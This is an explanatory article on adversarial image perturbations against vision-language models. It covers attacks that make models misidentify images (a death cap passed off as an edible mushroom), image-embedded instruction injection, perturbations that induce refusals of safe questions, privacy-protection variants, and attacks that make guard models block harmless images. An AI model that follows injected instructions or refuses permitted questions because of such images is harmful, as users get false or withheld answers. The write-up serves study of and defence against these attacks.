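# Perturbed images from social media and other untrusted sources: how they mislead vision-language models, and who is responsible

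## How a stranger's image can change a model's answer

A vision-language model (VLM), which some researchers call a multimodal large language model, is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models, and people use them to identify objects, check news photos and compare products. Many of the pictures come from strangers, who can alter them before putting them online so that they look much the same to people but a model misreads them or refuses to discuss them. A small change to an image's pixels, computed to alter a model's behaviour, is called a perturbation.

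Suppose a user saves a photo of a wild mushroom from a social network, where the poster recommends picking the same kind, and asks an assistant whether it is safe to eat. The assistant says yes, but the photo shows a death cap, the species behind most fatal mushroom poisonings. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, got nearly this result from Grok, the assistant on X. They perturbed a death-cap photo so that the numbers a model computes from it resembled those for an edible oyster mushroom. The other common outcome is a refusal. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, perturbed harmless images so that ordinary questions about them drew replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." In both cases, the user had no obvious way to find out what went wrong.

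### From pixels to an answer

A typical VLM has three parts. The vision encoder turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. A projector converts the embedding into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then uses the converted embedding and the user's question to write the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

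LLaVA, an open model that Liu and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), shows how thin the middle part can be. Its first projector was a single matrix multiplication:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \quad \text{with } Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the encoder's output and $W$ the projector. The result, $H_v$, is a sequence of "visual tokens", each with as many numbers as the language model uses for a word. The language model receives these tokens alongside the question and has no other access to the image. If the encoder's output for a death cap resembles its output for an oyster mushroom, the language model may therefore mistake one for the other.

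LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, a public model trained to give a picture and its written description similar embeddings. VLM developers often use CLIP unchanged. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a LLaVA recipe that trains the projector, and later some of the language model, but not the encoder. Anyone who downloads the right version of CLIP therefore has the same encoder as LLaVA. All four open models that Shao and colleagues tested also use encoders from the CLIP family.

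*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known explanation of why a change too small to notice can move the embedding far, which is that many tiny changes add up. The simplest possible model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, so a perturbation $\eta$ shifts its output by $w^\top \eta$, where $w$ is the list of weights. If no value may change by more than a limit ε, the shift is largest when every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and this largest shift grows in proportion to the number of values. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue one. With a limit of 8/255, the shift can reach about 4,700 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels itself out, and if all weights are equally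 large, its typical shift is about 12 times the size of a weight. Ordinary photographic grain therefore disturbs the output far less than a computed perturbation of the same size.

Real encoders are not linear, and the explanation is probably incomplete. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that linear classifiers do not always have this weakness, and lists competing explanations. One is that models rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help to tell categories apart but that a tiny change can overwrite. As of *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), researchers had not agreed on the cause.

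Perturbing a photo can make CLIP score it as a closer match to an unrelated sentence than a picture generated from that sentence. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. With one version of CLIP, unrelated photos scored 0.142 on average against randomly chosen sentences, and pictures that an image generator had made from those sentences scored 0.313. After a perturbation that took about 0.6 seconds to compute, the unrelated photos scored 0.570.

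### Computing the perturbation

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the most that any pixel value may change. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows every value in the image to move up to 8 steps in either direction. A value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Many researchers treat 8/255 as close to invisible, though this is partly convention. Shao and colleagues justify the figure by its use in earlier papers.

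Within that budget, the poster (whoever perturbs the image and puts it online) looks for the change that best produces the desired answer. In general form:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{q \in Q} L\big(M(x+\delta,\, q),\; y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The original image is $x$, the perturbation is $\delta$, and the model is $M$. The set $Q$ contains questions that users might ask, and $y$ is the answer the poster wants. The loss $L$ is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. The condition on the right limits the change to any single value to at most ε.

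The usual method for such a problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). For each colour value in the image, the gradient gives the direction in which a small nudge would make the wanted answer more likely. The poster's program computes the gradient, moves every value a small step in that direction, and pulls back any value that has overshot the budget (the "projection"). With steps of 3, the value of 120 might go to 123, then 126, then 129, and the projection would return it to 128. The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Madry and colleagues argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that a model which withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. PGD has since become the standard attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

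Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone has full access to the weights of an open model such as LLaVA, so a poster can compute a perturbation directly on the target model, which is called a white-box attack. The weights of ChatGPT and Claude are secret, so the poster must compute the perturbation on a public model and rely on it also working on the target, which is called transfer. Perturbations that make an encoder mistake one picture for another often transfer, but those that plant instructions usually do not.

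### Who sees and controls what

Four parties stand between the altered pixels and the wrong answer, and each of them has only part of the picture.

| Party | Sees | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Poster | The original and the perturbed image; any model with public weights | The pixels, and where the image first appears |
| Platform (the social network, shop or code repository that carries the image) | The uploaded file and the account behind it | Whether the image stays up; resizing and compression |
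| User | The perturbed image and the model's answer | The question, and the choice of assistant |
| Provider (the company that runs the model) | The image, the question and the answer | The model, its filters, and any processing of the image before the encoder |

Only the poster has both the original image and the perturbed one, so the user, the platform and the provider would each need to notice a problem from the perturbed version alone. The poster loses all influence once the image is online. Shao and colleagues assume a poster who can publish images but cannot change the model, its training or the user's question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, make nearly the same assumption, and add that the poster may have computed the perturbation on a different model from the one the user picks. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues point out, though,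 that an attacker can probably test an image on the target assistant from a private account before releasing it.

One company can hold two of these roles. When users ask Grok questions on X, the platform and the model provider can be the same company. In a scenario described by Shao and colleagues, the poster is a model provider that spreads images that trigger refusals when users ask a rival's model about them.

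### Jailbreaks and hidden text are different problems

Much of the research on adversarial images concerns jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and uses a specially computed image to get dangerous instructions that the model was trained not to give. The image can look like static, and the reply can ignore what the image shows, because only the attacker sees them. Someone who posts an image to target other people has a harder task. The image must look ordinary enough for somebody to save it, and the answer must be plausible enough for that person to believe, unless the goal is to make the model refuse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that jailbreak methods are of no use against an unwitting user.

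More training in honesty or refusal does not correct the encoder's output. A user who asks about a mushroom has made no harmful request for the model to refuse, and the model's answer is honest but describes the wrong mushroom. Safety filters can also be attacked. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse of a jailbreak, in which a guardrail misclassifies safe input as unsafe.

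People also place text in images to steer a model, sometimes in plain sight and sometimes in a shade almost identical to the background. This works only if the model can recognise the words. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that near-invisible text failed against three open models (MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP), which could not reliably read even black letters on white. That result is weak evidence about current assistants, which read text in images well. However well a model reads, faint text still differs from the kind of perturbation described here, because somebody who turns up the contrast can find the words, while the perturbation contains none.

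### The question that the poster cannot see

The main technical difficulty is that the poster has to choose the pixels before any user has asked a question. A perturbation that works only when the user types "Describe this image" would have little practical use. Three groups worked on versions of this problem within a few months in 2023.

In July 2023, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues hid instructions in images and described the user as the victim of third-party content (*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*). Because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, they proposed using a set of plausible questions instead. One of their attacks exploited the chat history. The perturbation makes the model begin its first reply by stating that it will follow an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The model receives that statement again at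 every turn as part of the conversation, and its later answers comply. These were proofs of concept with two clear weaknesses. The instruction appears in the first reply, where the user can read it, and the researchers set no limit on the size of the perturbation.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) limits how much the attacker can change each pixel. It considers malicious content providers who use altered images to send honest users to dangerous websites or give them false information. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255 of its range, the attack made OpenFlamingo, an open model, caption unrelated photos with "Please reset your password" in 52% of cases. At 4/255, it succeeded every time. A longer sentence about vaccine side effects was harder to produce, with success rates of 4% at the smaller limit and 84% at the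 larger. Spoiling a caption took far fewer optimisation steps than dictating one. Ten steps cut the standard caption-quality score by more than half, while the attack that dictated a caption succeeded on only 12% of images after a hundred steps. The captioning tests always used the same prompt, so they don't show whether the attack works when the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask.

In *Image Hijacks* (September 2023), Bailey, Ong and colleagues computed a single image against 52,000 instructions and tested it on 1,000 others. The image was meant to make LLaVA answer every instruction with the same sentence, an invitation to download a guide from malware.com, and only exact matches counted. The attack succeeded 99% of the time at a perturbation limit of 8/255, 94% at 4/255 and 0% at 2/255. Schlarmann and Hein reached 52% at 1/255, which suggests that covering many possible questions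 requires a larger perturbation, although the models and target sentences differ too much for a firm comparison. Making LLaVA answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome was harder. An image designed to do this succeeded on 5% of test questions at 8/255 and on 85% with no limit. The malware.com images scored 0% on a VLM that had not been used to compute them.

This approach works mainly because it optimises the image using guessed questions, which Shao and colleagues call shadow questions. They had GPT-4 write fifty general questions for an image, and LLaVA-1.5 refused to answer in 88% of cases on one set of everyday photos. They also adapted an earlier jailbreak method, which optimises the image without any question, to cause refusals, and it did so in 2% of cases.

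There is also a way to avoid guessing. In the designs described above the encoder processes the image without reference to the question, so a poster can leave the answer alone and aim at the embedding. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues do this by choosing a second picture, the target, and solving

$$\max_{x'} \sum_{f \in E} \mathrm{Sim}\big(f(x'),\, f(\text{target})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

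where $x'$ is the perturbed image, $E$ a collection of public encoders and Sim a measure of how alike two embeddings are. No question appears in the formula. If the attack works, the model answers whatever the user asks as though the target were in front of it.

With this method, the poster gives up control over the answer's wording and can obtain only answers that an unaltered picture could produce. Some lies can't be produced this way. If a user asks Grok who died today, no photograph of Elon Musk will make it name him, because a model with access to current news finds nothing to support the claim. A poster who also writes the question can avoid this limit by putting a headline about a dead billionaire in the visible image, making the image's embedding match that of a photo of Musk, and asking only "who is it?"

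## Images that make a model refuse: sabotage and privacy protection

Making a model refuse suits someone who posts an image without being able to see the user's question. A false answer has to fit what the user asked, but "I can't assist with that request" is a believable reply to a question about a mushroom, a street or a face. Shao and colleagues used this in 2024 in MLLM-Refusal, a method that an AI company could use to sabotage its rivals. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, turns almost the same method into a privacy tool that people could use to stop AI models from analysing their photos.

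### A company that sabotages its rivals

In MLLM-Refusal, the poster runs its own VLM and relies on users of competing models to come across its perturbed images. The competing models refuse to discuss these images while the poster's model answers, so some users may switch to it.

Shao and colleagues set three goals for the perturbation. *Effectiveness* means that the targeted models refuse safe prompts, in which neither the image nor the question contains anything harmful. *Locality* means that other models, above all the poster's own, go on answering. *Stealthiness* means that people can hardly see the change. The poster's program looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

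$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|\,|Q|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\; \sum_{q \in Q} p_M\big(R \mid x+\delta,\, q\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of targeted models, $Q$ a set of guessed questions and $R$ a refusal sentence. $p_M$ is the probability that model $M$ replies with $R$ when it receives the perturbed image and the question $q$. The program maximises effectiveness, measured as the average probability of a refusal over all the models and questions. The limit on $\delta$ represents stealthiness. Locality does not appear in the formula. Shao and colleagues expected it to arise anyway, because every VLM has its own projector, and the program never takes the poster's model into account.

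The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. This product quickly gets very small. If each of ten tokens has a probability of one half, the sentence has a probability of about one in a thousand. The program therefore minimises the sum of the negative logarithms of the token probabilities, which is easier to optimise. Using logarithms also changes which perturbation is chosen. Suppose one perturbation produces refusal probabilities of 99% and 1% on two questions, and another produces 50% on both. The averages are equal, but the second perturbation has a much lower sum, because a probability near zero adds a large penalty. This helps a poster who doesn't know the real question and so needs a perturbation that works at least fairly well on every guessed question.

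The search uses the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, with a few randomly picked questions in each round. It took 45.6 minutes of GPU time per image with fifty guessed questions and LLaVA-1.5 as the target. A thousand images would take about 760 GPU-hours, which is a small expense for an AI company.

GPT-4 supplied ten refusal sentences, and the program draws one at random for each image so that the refusals vary. The sentences are similar, though. Two are identical, and nine say that the model cannot "assist with" the request. The other is "Sorry, I can't provide that information."

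### Guessing what the user will ask

Shao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shadow questions, according to how much the poster knows:

- *Exact* shadow questions are the ones that users will really ask. Somebody who posts a painting might expect "Who is the artist of this image?" The experiments used one exact question per image.
- *Similar* shadow questions cover a topic. The poster writes one example and has a language model rephrase it ten times.
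- *General* shadow questions assume no knowledge. A language model invents fifty questions that somebody might ask about an image, such as "What is happening in this image?" or "How many objects are in this image?"

A saboteur who scatters images across the internet will rarely know exactly what users will ask about them, so the results for general questions are the most relevant here.

Raising the number of guessed questions from twenty to more than forty lifted LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate from about 86% to 88%, and adding more beyond about forty made little difference. With similar or general questions, refusals became rarer after 1,500 rounds of searching, probably because the perturbation fit the guessed questions too closely.

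Raising the perturbation budget above 8/255 also reduced refusals. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a good one must still exist at the larger budget, but the search finds one that works for the fifty guessed questions and fails on the real one. Bailey and colleagues, who optimised over 52,000 instructions, got better results from larger budgets. A poster with many more guesses might therefore also benefit from a larger budget, though the change to the image would be more visible.

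### How often the models refused

The experiments covered four open models: LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP. The images came from VQAv2 and GQA, which pair photos with questions, TextVQA, which has questions about text in images, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces for which the researchers added questions. They drew 100 image-question pairs from each collection and gave each pair to the model three times. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply was a refusal, based on words such as "sorry" or "unfortunately".

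The table shows how often the models refused questions about the image, averaged over the four collections. In each case, the person who posted the image had computed the perturbation on the same model that the user asked.

| Targeted model | Exact shadow questions | Similar shadow questions | General shadow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 89% | 93% | 93% |
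| Qwen-VL-Chat | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| InstructBLIP | 93% | 90% | 81% |
| Average | 93% | 92% | 88% |

On VQAv2 alone, LLaVA-1.5 refused in 94%, 88% and 88% of cases, and never when the images were unaltered. The method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which the researchers adapted for comparison, produced refusals in 65%, 62% and 51% of cases. That method raises the probability of one token at a time, while MLLM-Refusal works on the whole sentence at once.

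On average, models refused more often when the poster knew more about the question, but MiniGPT-4 refused least often when the poster knew the exact question. Small differences between single results may be chance, since a refusal rate of 88% on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about six percentage points. InstructBLIP's lower rate under general questions is probably real, because it was below or equal to the other models' rates in nearly every collection. Shao and colleagues suspect that InstructBLIP's projector, by far the largest of the four, extracts more stable information from a perturbed image.

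Refusal rates were highest on average for CelebA, and the researchers suggest that safety training has made models quick to refuse when they see a face. The questions may also have contributed. The researchers asked GPT-4 for questions about a person's private information, and the ten it supplied include "Who is this person?", "What is this person's sexual orientation?" and "Does this person have any health issues?" The researchers count these as safe, but a cautious model might refuse some of them even when the image is unaltered. The only refusal rate the paper gives for unaltered images is zero, for LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2, so it is unclear how many of the CelebA refusals the perturbation caused.

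A perturbed image can also make a model refuse later, unrelated questions if the user changes the subject without opening a new chat. To test this, the researchers paired the perturbed images with general-knowledge questions such as "What is a likely consequence of ignorance of rules?" Even with perturbations computed from general questions about images, the models refused 86% of the time.

LLaVA-1.5 answered 92% of the VQAv2 questions correctly on unaltered images and 3% on perturbed ones. If 88% of the replies to perturbed images were refusals, about 9% were wrong answers. When the researchers repeated the same question in one chat, the refusal rate under general shadow questions fell from 88% to about 70%, but they do not report whether the additional answers were right.

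### Why sabotage of commercial assistants remains unproven

The perturbations had little effect on models they didn't target. Those computed on LLaVA-1.5 made MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP each refuse 1% of unrelated questions, and Qwen-VL-Chat 8%. Someone posting an image can also target several models at once. A joint perturbation against LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat led to refusal rates of 90%, 80% and 80%, while InstructBLIP, which it didn't target, never refused. That test used only ten image-question pairs, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the contrast between the targeted models and InstructBLIP is clear.

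The perturbation that makes MiniGPT-4 refuse doesn't affect InstructBLIP, although both models have the same type of vision encoder. If it worked only by confusing the encoder, it should have affected both. The refusal probably depends on what the projector and the language model, which the two models don't share, do with the encoder's output.

Locality lets a saboteur target one model without affecting others, but it also makes closed models harder to attack. Shao and colleagues name Google and OpenAI as examples of competing companies, but neither publishes the weights of its leading models, so the perturbation would have to transfer from an open one. The near-zero refusal rates on untargeted models suggest that it would not. The experiments therefore demonstrate sabotage of open models and products built on them, not of ChatGPT or Gemini. Customised copies of an open model may well remain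 vulnerable, since LLaVA-1.5 still refused about 60% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned it specifically to resist such images.

Other steps in the scenario are also untested. The researchers fed the images directly to the models at 224 × 224 pixels, whereas social networks resize and compress photos. They did not estimate how often users of a rival's model would run into the images. The four models are also old. All were available by 2024, and each had a language model of seven billion parameters. The second paper partly addresses this last limitation.

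### The same method as a privacy tool

VLMs can infer a lot about people from their posts. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested this on a synthetic benchmark and reports scores of up to 78 for attributes such as occupation and hobbies when the models received both images and text. The average score from text alone was about 4. Income was hard to infer, with every model scoring below 6. Somebody who collects photos in bulk could use such a model to sort strangers by job or habits without viewing the photos.

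ImageProtector, the method in *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao et al., proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026), is meant to prevent this. Before uploading a photo, its owner adds a perturbation that makes models refuse every question about it. ImageProtector uses the same formula, search procedure and ten refusal sentences (including the duplicate) as MLLM-Refusal. The ten CelebA questions are also the same, but the 2024 paper presented them as ordinary questions from innocent users, while the 2026 paper treats them as attempts to invade someone's privacy.

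| | MLLM-Refusal (2024) | ImageProtector (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster | An AI company | The owner of the photo |
| Person who asks about the image | An innocent user of a rival's model | A "malicious actor" looking for private details |
| Shadow questions | Guesses at what users want to know | Guesses at what a snoop wants to know |
| Refusals by models the poster did not target | Unwanted | Welcome, but rare |
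| Formula, budget, refusal sentences | Average probability of a refusal, 8/255, ten sentences | The same |

The refusal rates for the four older models are also identical to those of 2024, down to the second decimal, so they don't independently confirm the earlier results. The new evidence comes from two models released in 2025, Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL, which use encoders of a different design. They refused in 100% and 98% of cases with exact shadow questions, and in 83% and 82% with general ones. The attack therefore works on more recent open models, although they resisted general shadow questions better than three of the four older ones. Shao and colleagues repeat that all models refused most often on the face images of CelebA, but with general shadow questions Phi-4-multimodal refused more often on VQAv2 (87%) than on CelebA (81%).

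A high refusal rate doesn't yet show that the tool protects anyone. The experiment had no reference answers for the CelebA questions, so the researchers could not check whether the models would have revealed anything true about an unprotected photo. Refusing to guess a stranger's income protects little if the model could not have guessed it accurately.

ImageProtector also lacks the locality goal, because a private person wants every model to refuse, whereas a company wants its own model to keep answering. The near-zero refusal rates on untargeted models, which the 2024 paper lists as an achievement, are a serious weakness for privacy protection. The owner of a photo has to guess which model a snoop will use, and a snoop who gets a refusal can try another. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs access to the model's weights and so cannot target closed models. They argue in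 defense that bulk analysis is more likely to run on open models, since commercial services limit the number of requests and may notice suspicious patterns. That is plausible for mass collection, but it doesn't help a person whose former partner uploads a single photo to ChatGPT.

The countermeasures in the paper likewise mean something different once the poster is the one in need of protection:

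- Adding random noise to the image brought LLaVA-1.5's refusals from above 90% to almost zero, and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 92% to about 80%.
- DiffPure, which adds noise and then has an image-generating model clean the picture, brought refusals below 20% in one step and near zero in two. Accuracy fell to 82% and 78%, and answering took 8% and 13% longer.
- Fine-tuning the model on perturbed images left about 60% of refusals in place and also lowered accuracy.

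The researchers conclude that none of these removes the protection without a drawback. The drawback matters for a company under attack, because it would have to treat every user's images this way. A snoop can submit each photo unaltered and add noise only to those the model refuses, so he loses accuracy only on those photos. It is unclear how much he would learn from them, because the paper does not report how accurately LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about a protected photo after the noise has stopped the refusals. Still, because random noise can stop the refusals, the protection is better suited to deterring careless collectors than determined ones.

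Computing time is another obstacle for individuals. Each image takes 45.6 GPU-minutes, so protecting an album of fifty photos against just one model would take 38 GPU-hours.

### Refusing private questions and answering the rest

ImageProtector blocks every question, including a blind relative's request for a description or a friend's question about which flowers are in the garden. A perturbation that blocked only private questions would be less of a nuisance. Fan, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Who Can See Through You?* (December 2025). For each photo, their program raises the probability of replies such as "Unknown" or "Don't know" to private questions and lowers it for other questions. It gives private questions a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.4, and keeps the perturbation within a budget of 6/255.

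The researchers tested the protection on 522 photos and three open models. InstructBLIP answered 94% of private questions about the unaltered photos and 14% after protection, while the share of other questions it answered fell only from 97% to 95%. When the researchers left out the second aim, another model, BLIP-2, answered 75% of the harmless questions, compared with 91% when they included it. The protection was weaker against private questions that the program had not been given. InstructBLIP answered 32% of those and a third model, Otter, answered 36%. Perturbations computed on one model also had little effect on the others.

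*Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same goal with a method called ProAda, published in October 2026. By its authors' account, it rejects over 90% of harmful questions and preserves the answers to over 90% of legitimate ones. "Harmful" here means private, for example a question about a person's age or the number on a credit card. The program alternates between two tasks:

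$$\min_{\delta}\,\max_{\tau}\; L\big(f(x+\delta,\; q_h+\tau),\; \text{Unknown}\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta,\; q_g),\; f(x,\, q_g)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model's answer, $q_h$ is a harmful question, $q_g$ is a legitimate one, and $L$ measures how far an answer is from the wanted one. The task on the right keeps the model's answer to a legitimate question close to its answer for the original photo. The task on the left moves the answer to a harmful question towards the word "Unknown". A second perturbation in the left task, $\tau$, changes the numbers that represent the question to make "Unknown" less likely. The image then has to produce "Unknown" for a harder version of the question, and so for a wider range of wordings.

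Without a check, $\tau$ could turn a private question into something harmless, and the image would learn to block the wrong questions. A small classifier therefore examines each altered question, and the program discards the alteration if the question no longer counts as harmful. In a test with equal numbers of steps for the two tasks, removing this check lowered the share of preserved legitimate answers from 95.5% to 61.7%. The standard version takes nine steps on harmful questions for every step on a legitimate one. (One other ablation is harder to trust: the results without $\tau$ equal, to the last decimal, those for replacing "Unknown" with "maybe", which suggests a copying error.)

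The main result comes from a test of BLIP-2, an open model from 2023, on 200 photos. BLIP-2 replied "Unknown" to 93.0% of harmful questions and kept 92.4% of its legitimate answers. The researchers scored the program on all the questions, including the fifth of the harmful ones and the twentieth of the legitimate ones that it had already used. This overlap probably explains little of the result. Even if BLIP-2 replied "Unknown" to every harmful question the program had used, it would still have done so for about 91% of the others, assuming the used questions made up a fifth of the harmful ones scored.

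The claim is weaker on other models. The next table shows how often a private answer changed in any way and how often a legitimate answer stayed nearly the same.

| Model the user asks | Model used to compute the perturbation | Private answers changed | Legitimate answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | BLIP-2 | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 77.6% |
| InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | 53.8% | 98.0% |
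| MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 | 37.3% | 86.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | BLIP-2 | 10.4% | 96.8% |

On LLaVA-1.5, the method lost more than a fifth of the legitimate answers even with full access to the model. Bai and colleagues report an average success rate of 92%, but that average counts the private questions twice, once for any change and once for "Unknown". In the tests on unfamiliar models, most legitimate answers survived because the perturbation had little effect. InstructBLIP gave the intended "Unknown" in only 9.6% of cases. Bai and colleagues report an overall score of 63.8% in these tests, but an image with no perturbation would score about 50% on the same measure, since it would keep every legitimate answer and block no private one.

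The percentages also make the line between harmful and legitimate questions look clearer than it is. The harmful list includes "How many people's faces are visible in this image?", while the legitimate list includes "How many people are captured in the image?" and "What is the socioeconomic context implied by the image?" Most legitimate questions are about whether an object is present or how many there are, so the 92.4% figure might be too high for more complex requests, such as comparing two jackets in a photo. The perturbation budget is 16/255, twice that of ImageProtector, so the changes are easier to see.

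Bai and colleagues say they are the first to explore images that adapt to the question. Fan and colleagues had done so ten months earlier, and ProAda's evaluation includes neither that earlier method nor ImageProtector. ProAda mainly adds the altered questions and the classifier that checks them. Its test for legitimate questions is also stricter, since the reply must closely resemble the original answer, while Fan and colleagues counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success. The 90% claim holds for one old model, to which the photo's owner has full access, and for a list of fairly simple questions.

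### Protection that misleads instead

Some privacy tools work without making the model refuse. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) hides chosen regions of a photo from the model and leaves the rest readable. In tests on LLaVA, InstructBLIP and a version of BLIP-2, models detected the hidden regions up to 98% less often. Someone could hide a child's face or a house number this way and still let the model describe the rest of the photo.

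*Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CloakDiff, which addresses a weakness shared by ImageProtector and ProAda: the photo's owner rarely knows which model a snoop will use. CloakDiff uses a public CLIP encoder to move the photo's embedding towards that of a different picture, so the model misreads the photo instead of refusing to discuss it. Lu, Li and colleagues report that this also works on models they had no access to. CloakDiff also hides the original photo inside the protected one, so the owner can later recover it from the protected file alone. If the recovery program becomes public, a snoop could recover the original too.

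These tools may leave an innocent user worse off than a refusal would, because someone who gets a refusal at least knows that the answer is missing. A user who asks about a photo treated with CloakDiff may get a fluent description of something that isn't there, with no sign that the owner wanted privacy. The technique closely resembles the one that made Grok mistake a death cap for an oyster mushroom, though the intention is benign.

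### Why the user cannot tell the poster's motive

Someone who sees a photo of a street market online might ask an assistant which city it shows and get the reply "Sorry, I can't assist with that request." A rival of the assistant's provider may have perturbed the photo, or the photographer may have done so to keep the location private. The user cannot tell which, because the formula's only inputs are the models, the guessed questions and the refusal sentence, and both papers draw that sentence from the same list.

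Each paper also considers only one kind of person asking: the 2024 paper assumes that everyone who asks is innocent, and the 2026 paper assumes that the person who asks is malicious. Both kinds of people will ask about a perturbed photo on a public page. If a curious traveller and a stalker both ask where the photo was taken, ImageProtector cannot block only the stalker, because their questions are identical. ProAda has the same limit, since it distinguishes between questions and not between people. The effect on the traveller is the same as under sabotage, whether or not the owner owes such users anything.

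The wording of an induced refusal doesn't reveal the interference either. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) notes that VLMs typically refuse in standard phrases learned during safety training, and the ten sentences imitate such phrases. This style of refusal may be changing. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that open models such as Qwen2.5-Omni still refuse briefly and explicitly, while closed models such as Meta's Muse Spark tend to warn of possible harm and suggest safer alternatives. A curt apology from one of these closed models would look unusual. But a poster could choose a longer sentence as the target, and Shao and colleagues point out that their formula works with any reply.

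Models also refuse some harmless requests when no poster has altered the image. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) compared models' replies to harmless requests sent alone and with a blank image attached. The blank image made no difference for neutral requests, but it led to many more refusals of requests that sound harmful but aren't. A model's own caution may therefore lead it to refuse a user's delicate question about a photo. The refusal can also come from a guard model, a separate filter that checks requests before the main model answers.

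A simple test can sometimes narrow down the cause of a refusal. If the assistant refuses to identify a person but will say what colour the wall is, its own rules are the likely reason. If it refuses both questions but answers them about another photo, a perturbation like that of MLLM-Refusal or ImageProtector becomes more likely. The test doesn't work for selective methods. A photo treated with ProAda is meant to get a normal answer about the wall and "Unknown" about the person, which are also the answers a careful model might give if it couldn't identify the person. Bai and colleagues found that "I am sorry" worked even better than "Unknown" as the target reply, so the photo could just as easily produce an apology. A saboteur could use the same technique to block only questions about a product's price, for example, and a user who got good answers to everything else would have little reason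 to suspect the image.

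## Harmless images that a safety filter blocks

Many services screen requests with a guard model before the main model receives them. Someone who posts an image can attack only the guard. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, which appeared at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, Shi and colleagues perturbed photos of everyday scenes until open guard models flagged them as violent, sexual or otherwise forbidden. One of their sample photos shows a teal van parked on a residential street. If someone downloads a perturbed copy of such a photo and asks an image editor to paint the van red, the guard may block the request, and the user may see a message saying the request broke a rule about violent crime.

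In this scenario, the person who posts the image is a competitor of the service or someone who wants to disrupt it. After enough false alarms, people stop trusting the filter, and some may switch it off, which would also let harmful requests through.

### A verdict and a category

A guard model $G$ takes an image $x$ and a question $q$ and returns two things:

$$G(x, q) = (y, c)$$

The verdict $y$ is either "safe" or "unsafe", and $c$ is the risk category if $y$ is "unsafe". Llama Guard 3 Vision, an open guard model from Meta, outputs both as a short text such as "unsafe, S1: Violent Crimes". Its thirteen categories range from violent crimes to defamation and false information about elections. LLaVA-Guard, another open model, has nine categories, including animal cruelty. If the verdict is "safe", the service passes the request to the main model. Otherwise it rejects the request and tells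 the user which category the content violated.

The main model refuses a request after processing the image and the question, whereas a guard's block stops the request from reaching the main model, so that model's ability to recognise a parked van doesn't help. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that a guard's block replaces the model's reply. One request therefore cannot produce both a block and a refusal, and anyone who runs the system can count the two separately by searching for the guard's fixed message.

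A block message that cites violent crime also implies that the user did something wrong, unlike a generic refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." The service may keep a record of the supposed violation.

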